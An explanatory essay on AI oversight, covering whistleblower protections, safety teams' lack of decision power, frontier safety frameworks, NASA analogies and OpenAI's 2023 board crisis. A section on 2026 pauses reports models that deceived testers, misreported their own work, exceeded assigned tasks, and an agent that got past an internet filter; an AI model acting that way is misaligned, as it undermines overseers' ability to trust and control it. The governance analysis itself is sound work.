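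Nobody has reported that OpenAI punished the two employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. If it had, SB 53 would have protected them only if they had safety jobs and could show either a breach of the act or a risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A break-in at one company might not reach that scale. In New York, they would have needed a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific, but the law sets no minimum number of victims.

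OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the federal bill is better than California's act because it covers more people and more kinds of disclosure. That is right about paid staff, but both laws leave out most embedded evaluators. Because METR takes no fee, its staff are neither the developers' employees nor their contractors. If Anthropic ended METR's access over something METR had told a regulator, METR would probably have no claim under the federal bill. Gitau and colleagues would extend the law to anyone a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They cite a useful precedent in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron accounting scandal. Early rulings on that act excluded many people who worked for subsidiaries, and Congress had to amend it in 2010 to include them.

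### A bipartisan bill that has not passed

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, lists 22 groups that back the bill. It went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered an almost identical version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

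The defence bill then stalled for other reasons. Democrats objected to its funding level and to military action involving Iran, and a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July. The Senate had still not begun debate in early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut a single senator can block, and that the bill was still pending on 5 November.

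If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. Half of the bill's original Senate sponsors are Democrats, so the change in control will not necessarily hurt its chances.

Congress could also weaken existing protection if it overrides state AI laws. The Great American AI Act, a draft in the House of Representatives, contains its own whistleblower protections but would freeze state AI laws for three years. Employees who are protected only when they report a violation lose that protection if the legal duty behind it disappears. The White House has opposed some state bills directly. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have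 given whistleblowers a right to sue. The bill cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the administration wrote to the majority leader.

### What happened to earlier whistleblowers

There have been too few AI whistleblower cases to measure how well these laws work, so the best evidence comes from other industries. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, more than auditors (10 per cent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of American financial markets (7 per cent). Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13 per cent. Of the employees whose names were known, 82 per cent said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or seen their duties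 change significantly as a result.

Financial rewards seemed to make employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. Such fraud is common in health care because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the health care frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The gap is large, though other differences between the industries may explain some of it.

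Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied individual whistleblowers to advise on a whistleblower office for AI. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Beri spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, looking for 58 facts in interviews, news reports and academic work. Where information was missing, they reported results as a range. The low end counts only the cases known to fit, and the high end also counts every unknown case.

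| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Apparently moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Grudge as a motive | At least 33% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, which may be why financial motives look unimportant here. Beri and Baker therefore still recommend rewards, citing experiments and the SEC's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information.

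All 30 whistleblowers eventually succeeded and became well known, so the sample excludes people who stayed silent and those whose reports went nowhere. It probably exaggerates retaliation, because an employee whose manager quietly fixed the problem would not be on Wikipedia, while one whose employer hounded her makes a better story. It probably also understates anonymity, because whistleblowers whose identities stay secret can't become well known. The sample is also small. If 17 people in a random sample of 30 had suffered retaliation, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 73 per cent.

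Half of the 30 first told someone inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent made their last report to an outsider. This could mean that internal reporting usually fails, or it could reflect the same bias, if the cases that become famous are the ones where internal reporting failed.

### What a dismissed researcher would recover

Suppose a researcher has a salary of $400,000 a year and $3 million in unvested shares. Her employer dismisses her for reporting a danger, and she is out of work for 18 months. She wins her case, but by then she has taken another job and does not go back. She has lost $600,000 in salary and $3 million in shares, a total of $3.6 million.

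Under the federal bill, double back pay on her salary comes to $1.2 million. The rest depends on how a court treats the shares. The table assumes they would have vested evenly over the next four years, so $1.125 million worth would have vested while she was out of work. It excludes interest, legal costs and changes in the share price.

| Treatment of the shares | Award | Compared with her loss |
|---|---|---|
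| They do not count | $1.2 million | $2.4 million less |
| Those due to vest in the 18 months count as back pay, and the court doubles them | $3.45 million | $150,000 less |
| All of them count once, as compensatory damages | $4.2 million | $600,000 more |
| All of them count as back pay, and the court doubles them | $7.2 million | $3.6 million more |

The bill does not mention shares or define back pay. The last outcome is unlikely, because back pay normally covers what the worker would have received while she was out of work. The two middle ones are possible, since a court could award compensatory damages and "any other appropriate remedy". But Gitau and colleagues report that courts often regard such losses as speculative and that there is little case law on unvested shares. A California court has held that stock options are not wages. A court would find Anthropic's shares easier to value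 than OpenAI's, since only Anthropic's trade on a stock exchange.

The uncertainty matters when the researcher is deciding whether to speak up. If she thinks she has an even chance of winning and expects any award to exclude her shares, speaking up could cost her $3.6 million in return for an expected award of $600,000. Gitau and colleagues propose adding a few words to the bill so that back pay includes "equity or equity-like compensation". New York's phrase "other remuneration" already seems broad enough to include shares.

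An award of $1.2 million would also hardly deter a large developer. Gitau and colleagues report that one company spends $6 billion a year on shares for its staff, and the award is 0.02 per cent of that. They propose a separate fine for retaliation of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue, or up to $200 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

The bill offers no reward for reporting, and it would be hard to fund one from penalties under existing AI laws. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so even a 30 per cent share would be at most $300,000, less than a year of the researcher's salary. If the danger she reported broke no law, there would be no penalty to share, so rewards on the SEC's model would not encourage the warnings that current law protects least.

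Money would not solve every problem for workers on visas either. A researcher whose H-1B visa lets her stay only 60 days after losing her job might have to wait 180 days under the bill before she could sue. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting such workers stay and work for up to two years once they present credible evidence of retaliation, with renewals while the complaint is pending.

### Secrets, grudges and false alarms

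An employee who wants to prove that a model is dangerous may need to explain how it works, and a developer might object that this will leak its secrets to rivals or foreign governments. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* responds that the federal bill would let workers give trade secrets to oversight bodies but not to the public. This deals with much of the problem, but any member of Congress may receive a report under the bill, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate.

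Gitau and colleagues would also protect workers who go public when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. The EU directive already protects public disclosure in similar circumstances. This would help an employee whom officials ignored, but she would have to judge whether the danger was imminent, and nobody can take back a published secret. A law could reduce that risk by protecting public warnings that describe the danger without technical details, though such warnings are harder to believe, as the signatories of "Right to Warn" found.

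Companies may also worry that employees will report out of spite or because they expect to lose their jobs. Reports from people with grudges can still be true, as at least a third of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers seem to have had grudges and had still uncovered real wrongdoing. But the sample contains only successful reports, so it cannot show whether people with grudges make false reports more often.

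The reasonable-belief requirement filters out some bad claims, and under the aviation procedure a worker who files a frivolous complaint may have to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees. The objection is stronger against another proposal from Gitau and colleagues, that courts presume retaliation if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a report, as California does for some complaints. Safety researchers object so routinely that an employer that dismissed one would nearly always start the case at a disadvantage, though it could still rebut the presumption.

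The hardest objection to answer is that officials may be unable to tell a good report from a bad one. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. The other tips were not necessarily false, since many true tips never lead to an award. But Beri and Baker cite an estimate that the programme has only 30 to 50 staff, which would mean roughly 500 to 830 tips each a year. One of the 30 whistleblowers, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos, first warned the SEC about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud in 2000. He sent further warnings with detailed calculations, but the fraud went on until Madoff confessed in December 2008.

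An AI office would have to judge claims about unreleased models that few people outside the developer have seen. Beri and Baker recommend giving it enough money and staff to sort tips well, partly because people stop sending them if nothing happens. Doubt that anyone would act discouraged reporting in at least 40 per cent of their cases, about as often as fear of retaliation did.

### Hotlines, published policies and outside advice

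Most employees would probably rather have the company fix a problem than report it to the government. SB 53 requires large developers to provide a way for covered staff to report dangers anonymously. The company must give the person who reported the danger monthly updates on its investigation and tell its officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter. These requirements make it harder for a manager to suppress a report or for a director to claim ignorance. The EU directive requires employers with at least 50 workers to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and normally to give feedback within three months.

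Whistleblowers struggle to stay anonymous when only a few people know about a problem. If only five engineers have seen a test's results, a report that quotes those results narrows the possible sources to five people. An internal hotline is more useful when a company's leaders do not yet know about a danger than when they have already decided to accept it.

Staff also need to know the rules before they use a hotline. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, found that OpenAI was the only leading developer that had published its full whistleblowing policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, one of the groups behind Gitau and colleagues' analysis, campaigns for the others to publish theirs. A published policy lets lawyers and prospective employees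 check whether it covers contractors and lawful but dangerous conduct, and whether the person investigating a complaint reports to the executives involved.

Contracts can still discourage people who have a legal right to speak. The federal bill would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a protected whistleblower, but the company could still ask staff to sign one. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The report found that unenforceable agreements deter people who do not know they are unenforceable. The SEC forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements or other means to impede reports to it, and one case in the 2024 financial year ended in an $18 million penalty. A similar rule for AI would help employees who are still deciding whether to speak.

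An engineer may also want advice before she decides whether to report a concern. The AI Whistleblower Initiative helps insiders find lawyers, often free of charge, and offers grants for legal defence. Its Third Opinion service lets them ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The engineer could ask whether a certain kind of monitoring gap would be dangerous, and learn that her worry was mistaken before she risked her job over it. But the expert's answer might depend on the confidential details she had left out. Beri and Baker suggest that a government whistleblower office could include an advice body to help people work out whether they have reasonable cause to think a violation has occurred.

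## Safety teams that advise but do not decide

Members of a safety team can report a danger as part of their ordinary work, without a hotline or a lawyer, but at the leading developers other people decide what to do about it.

### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, into two levels. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. In a separate May 2026 document on how it complies with new laws, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

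OpenAI staff measure what a model can do, plan the safeguards, and write a report on each. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, then reviews both reports. It judges how much risk remains and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's top leadership can approve or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the leadership can also decide without the group's participation.

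Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in-house experts draft a report on the risks of the company's models and collect comments from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

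Google DeepMind discloses the least. Stelling and colleagues found that its framework refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", without naming them or specifying whether they advise or oversee. A February 2025 version gave two of the company's internal safety councils as examples.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Staff report on abilities and safeguards | In-house experts draft a risk report | Staff test for listed dangerous abilities |
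| Advice | Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues and, usually, trusted outsiders | Unclear |
| Decision | Top leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Unnamed "governance bodies" |
| Power to overrule | Board | Board and trust, whose approval some reports need | Unclear |

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the authority to stop a model therefore belongs to company leaders, who rank above the people who run the tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest either company has to a safety specialist with that authority, because the job includes approving development and release decisions. But the policy does not specify who prevails if the officer and the chief executive disagree. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, became the officer in 2024 while he was chief science officer, so he both helped to lead the research and judged its risks.

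Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, not with each model. If it decides that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so the analysis can appear after the model has started work on its successor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also describes a review before internal use begins.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time, but counts the required approvals among the parts that matter most. The board must approve any change, so the chief executive cannot rewrite the policy alone.

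### Who can object

Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score for governance, which covers who decides, who checks and who can object, was 20 per cent. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 75 per cent, so most could improve a good deal by copying what others already do.

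Ten of the 12 scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but seven scored 10 per cent or less for giving someone the job of challenging that decision.

| Part of the framework | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance overall | 35% | 49% | 12% |
| An executive responsible for risk | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| People or bodies that challenge management | 50% | 25% | 10% or less |
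| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 10% |

The companies also differed widely on whether staff can safely speak up. Anthropic scored 90 per cent, because it lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, promises not to retaliate and rules out contracts that would stop people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI scored 25 per cent. It had a whistleblower policy, but its framework did not promise to protect people who used it.

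These scores measure what companies write down, which may differ from what they do. xAI scored 75 per cent for its promises to whistleblowers but only 16 per cent for governance overall. The scores count Anthropic's commitment to pause training, which it has since dropped.

### Four teams and what became of them

A safety team also depends on the company's leaders for its staff, its computing power and its existence. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied harms such as bias. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which they wrote with several co-authors, warned that very large language models use a lot of energy, repeat the prejudices in their training text and can fool readers into thinking the models understand text. Google was building such models. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's staff from it. She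 set conditions for doing so, including an explanation of who had objected, and said she would arrange to leave if Google did not meet them. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, wrote that the paper ignored too much relevant work, including research on making models more efficient and less biased, and that its authors had given reviewers a day instead of the required two weeks. Google also objected to an email in which Gebru urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential documents and colleagues' private data outside the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google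 had treated Gebru. The team had lost both its leaders in less than three months. Google kept it under new management and promised to expand its ethics staff.

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing about half a dozen people, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never given it the promised share. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other research groups, saying this would help the company reach its safety goals. Sam Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

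Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the computing power it covered would have been a smaller share of the company's total each year, because the amount was fixed. If the total tripled every year, an amount equal to 20 per cent in July 2023 would be less than 7 per cent a year later and less than 1 per cent after three years.

In October 2024 Miles Brundage left OpenAI, where he advised on how ready the company and the world were for AGI. He wrote that neither was ready, and that he wanted more freedom to publish. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry. It disbanded his AGI Readiness team and moved its members to other teams. In February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which explained the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, its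 "chief futurist". The team had only six or seven members and no reported role in release decisions, so its closure is weaker evidence than the other cases that OpenAI was neglecting safety.

Leadership changes can also disrupt a team that survives. In 2025 OpenAI's head of preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post and became an intern on a healthcare team. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the company had by then put all its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. OpenAI said the one-year terms balanced experience with fresh perspectives. They could also make a leader more reluctant to oppose an executive who might manage her the following year.

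OpenAI's argument for spreading safety staff across the company has some merit. A researcher who works beside the people training a model may notice problems that a separate team would hear about months later. But she then answers to a manager who has to finish the model. A company that dissolves a safety team could show that it is still doing the work by publishing how many people and how much computing power it devoted to safety before and after the change.

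### What staff told researchers

Complaints about lost resources come mainly from people who left, but two older interview studies describe similar problems among "responsible AI" staff, most of whom were still doing that work. Their job is to make a company's products fairer and less harmful. Neither study was about safety teams at frontier developers.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations on four continents. Many said that responsibility was unclear, that performance targets did not reward their work, and that their employers acted mainly under outside pressure such as bad press. Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed about 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) and found that companies' stated policies often had little to do with what happened. Ethics staff struggled to get attention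 in companies organised around product launches, and their work was hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on, so pressing an ethical concern often meant one person taking a risk.

Neither sample was random, and people with grievances may have been more willing to talk. In another 2023 study, *It's about power*, David Widder and colleagues looked beyond ethics staff. They surveyed 115 people who worked on software, interviewed 21, and found that even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their ethical concerns.

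In May 2024, a planned launch date left OpenAI's safety team about a week to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks. Some team members told the Washington Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A safety team with only a week to test is less likely to find a reason to object to a launch, even if it has the formal power to block it.

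### What stopped OpenAI in 2026

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its assigned tasks without checking back, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, but was more persistent on hard tasks. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model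 on safety grounds.

In this case the process worked as its designers intended. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press. But none of these accounts identify who made the decision, or whether Jain could have stopped the release if the company's leaders had disagreed.

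OpenAI also gave up less with this decision than it might have. A model that misreports its own work is a poor product, so the safety team and the sales staff had some of the same reasons to hold it back. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had added two other models to its range the week before and planned to release more soon. A better test of the safety team's influence would be a model that customers wanted and competitors could match, but that was dangerous in a way users would not notice.

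Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for releasing them to users. This leaves open whether staff could keep using GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI's pauses went further, because they affected training. After the Hugging Face attack, the company suspended some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, the Press Trust of India reported, and within days paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models where these involved outside tools. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

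OpenAI paused work after a warning in one other case. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that the first Astra model, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for hacking, Reuters reported. It paused any internal work on the model where that work did not meet stricter controls.

| Stop | What it halted | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early August | Work on Astra without stricter controls | A finding about its hacking ability |
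| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning; the largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and use of top models with outside tools | Agents' unauthorised actions |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Early training of its next model; general release of new advanced models | No specific incident, according to Dario Amodei |

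WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, put off pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety. Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and better protect its models from theft. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones.

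All five stops came after the Hugging Face attack. Before it, OpenAI's executives had turned down the two employees who complained about poor monitoring. The attack may have made leaders more willing to act on test results they would once have accepted as a reasonable risk. That would fit the complaint from Rakova's interviewees that companies respond mainly to outside pressure. OpenAI did, however, hold back GPT-2 in 2019 without any such incident. If a developer takes warnings seriously only after an accident, it offers little protection against a danger whose first accident is a catastrophe.

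### Challenger and NASA's technical authority

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger is a classic case of managers overruling engineers. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters and let hot gas escape. The company recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), and the temperature was forecast to fall well below freezing overnight.

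NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers asked for time to talk privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then approved the launch over the engineers' objections. A seal failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

The presidential commission on the Challenger disaster found that the senior NASA officials who approved the launch did not know that Thiokol had originally advised against it or that its engineers still opposed it. The engineers had reported the danger, but their warning got only partway up the hierarchy. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a chief executive who approves a release without hearing that the testers had advised against it.

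The engineers' case was less clear then than it looks now. They had little data on cold launches, and one of the earlier flights with damaged seals had taken place in warm weather. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that both engineers and managers had spent years learning to accept damage to the seals as normal. Giving the engineers more power that night might have saved the crew, but it would not have corrected the habit Vaughan describes, which a safety team can also acquire.

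NASA set up a new safety office after the Challenger disaster, but the office's funding came from the programmes it was supposed to check. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, after managers had turned down engineers' requests for pictures of its damaged wing. The investigators recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, that would set technical requirements and decide on any exceptions. It would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. NASA adopted a version of this, in which specialists in engineering, safety and health can take a disagreement past the programme's managers, up to the head of the agency if necessary.

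In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could break off its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran the agency, overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery landed safely, but risky launches usually succeed, so this does not prove that Griffin was right. However, he knew when he made the decision that his specialists objected and why, whereas nobody at the top of NASA had known of engineers' objections before the Challenger launch in 1986.

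### Reporting lines, computing power and audit

An AI developer could copy the NASA arrangement by having its head of safety report to the board instead of to an executive responsible for products. The board would also set that person's pay, and any dismissal would need its approval. This would help most when executives do not want to hear bad news or pass it on, and less when the directors want the model released. A safety team that does not report to a product executive may also get less cooperation from the engineers it needs.

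Companies could protect a safety team's computing power in a similar way. A useful promise would guarantee the team a percentage of the company's current computing power, rather than of what it had when it made the promise, and would let someone outside management check each quarter that the team had received its share. The promise to the Superalignment team covered only the computing power the company had at the time, and the public could not check whether the team received it. If executives object that a fixed share wastes chips when the team has no good use for them, the team could lend out what it does not need, provided that it can take the chips back without asking permission.

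Internal audit would give the board another source of information. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), the lawyer Jonas Schuett proposes a team of employees who are independent of senior management and report directly to the board. They would assess whether the company's risk management works. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, auditors could have checked whether the monitors were running during tests, confirmed the two employees' complaint and told the directors. Schuett also suggests that whistleblowers could contact the auditors. He warns that auditors would slow things down, that management could capture them, and that their value would depend on how well they spot practices that do not work.

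Some checks of this kind already exist, but they are narrow. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its own procedures, but the review does not assess whether those procedures kept risk low. Microsoft scored highest of the 12 companies on internal audit, at 50 per cent, because its framework falls under its general audit arrangements.

### What a veto would change

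These measures would get a warning to the board, but they would not halt a model. A veto would let the safety team halt one itself, and the company would have to decide how many people must agree before the veto is used. Suppose three reviewers each object to 80 per cent of dangerous models and mistakenly object to 10 per cent of safe ones, and their errors are independent.

| Who can halt a release | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped by mistake |
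|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer | 99% | 27% |
| Any two together | 90% | 3% |
| Only all three together | 51% | 0.1% |

If three reviewers made errors independently, requiring two of them to agree before stopping a release would avoid most mistaken stops and give up a little safety. The benefit would be smaller if they relied on the same tests, because they would tend to make the same errors. A company that can easily delay a release might still let any one reviewer stop it, at least until somebody has checked the objection.

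People can also get around a veto. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this when Daniel Kokotajlo described it to the New York Times in 2024, then confirmed it. A company could decide that a model falls just short of the level that requires review, use the model only internally, or replace the person who vetoed it. A veto is stronger if it covers internal use, if only the board of directors can remove its holder, and if engineers need the holder's approval to start a large training run or release a model to users.

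Some critics think that safety teams can make matters worse, because a company can reassure regulators and recruits by pointing to its safety team while ignoring what the team recommends. The team's research may also make riskier products possible. Paul Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop a way of training models on human judgements of their answers, partly to make AI do what people want. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off much of the current race among AI companies. Christiano has defended the work, arguing that someone would have developed such simple methods anyway and that researchers needed them to study harder problems.

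The critics' objection is strongest against a safety team whose advice outsiders cannot compare with the company's decisions. Developers could publish each recommendation from their safety staff next to the leadership's decision, with secrets removed, and report how often the two differed. Executives might then press the staff to soften their advice before writing it down, which is another reason not to let executives control the safety staff's pay. NASA was this open in 2006, when the public learned before Discovery flew that two of the agency's most senior specialists had voted against the launch.

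## Boards, trusts and advisory councils

A chief executive who ignores a safety team still answers to a board of directors. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their boards so that at least some directors would put the public ahead of profit. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

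### What a board needs to overrule management

To stop a risky release, a board needs its own sources of information, because directors who hear about a model only from the executives who want to release it will usually agree with them. The board also needs legal power over the release itself. The power to dismiss the chief executive is a poor substitute, since using it puts the whole company at risk. Directors must be hard to remove, or executives and investors could replace anyone who objects. Staff and investors must also accept the board's decision, because staff can leave, investors can withhold money, and the board still needs people to run the company.

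These conditions can work against each other. Directors nobody can remove are also hard to correct when they are wrong. A board that acts only when staff and investors will accept the result may never do anything that seriously harms their interests. Their resistance can also protect a company from a foolish board, however.

### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a company that could raise money from investors, but the non-profit's board kept control. The directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and they chose their own successors. Microsoft committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

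By November 2023 the board had shrunk to six people. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. Dismissing Altman took four votes, so everyone except Altman and Brockman had to agree.

On Friday 17 November the four directors announced that they had dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

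Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the directors to bring Altman back. Mira Murati, whom the directors had made interim chief executive, took his side. On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Hours later Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, announced that Altman and Brockman would join the company to lead a new AI team.

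On Monday, OpenAI's staff threatened in a letter to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. The staff wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and the new directors were Bret Taylor, a software executive who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

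### Why the directors lost

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and nobody could vote them out. They lost because staff and investors refused to accept the decision. Microsoft's offer of jobs let employees leave without much risk. The crisis also threatened a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors could have kept their seats, but OpenAI would have had hardly any staff left. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and already had a licence to its technology, so it could have carried on much of the work with the same people.

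They had also lacked reliable information. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety processes on several occasions. Keach Hagey describes one such occasion in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman. Altman told directors that the safety board OpenAI ran with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found it had approved only one.

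Much of the directors' case for firing Altman came from two executives, Sutskever and Murati. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the outside directors. He had relied heavily on material from Murati and acknowledged that some of his information was second-hand. By the Monday after the firing, both executives wanted Altman back. The directors may have withheld their evidence to protect their sources, but this left employees with little reason to trust the directors' judgement over Altman's.

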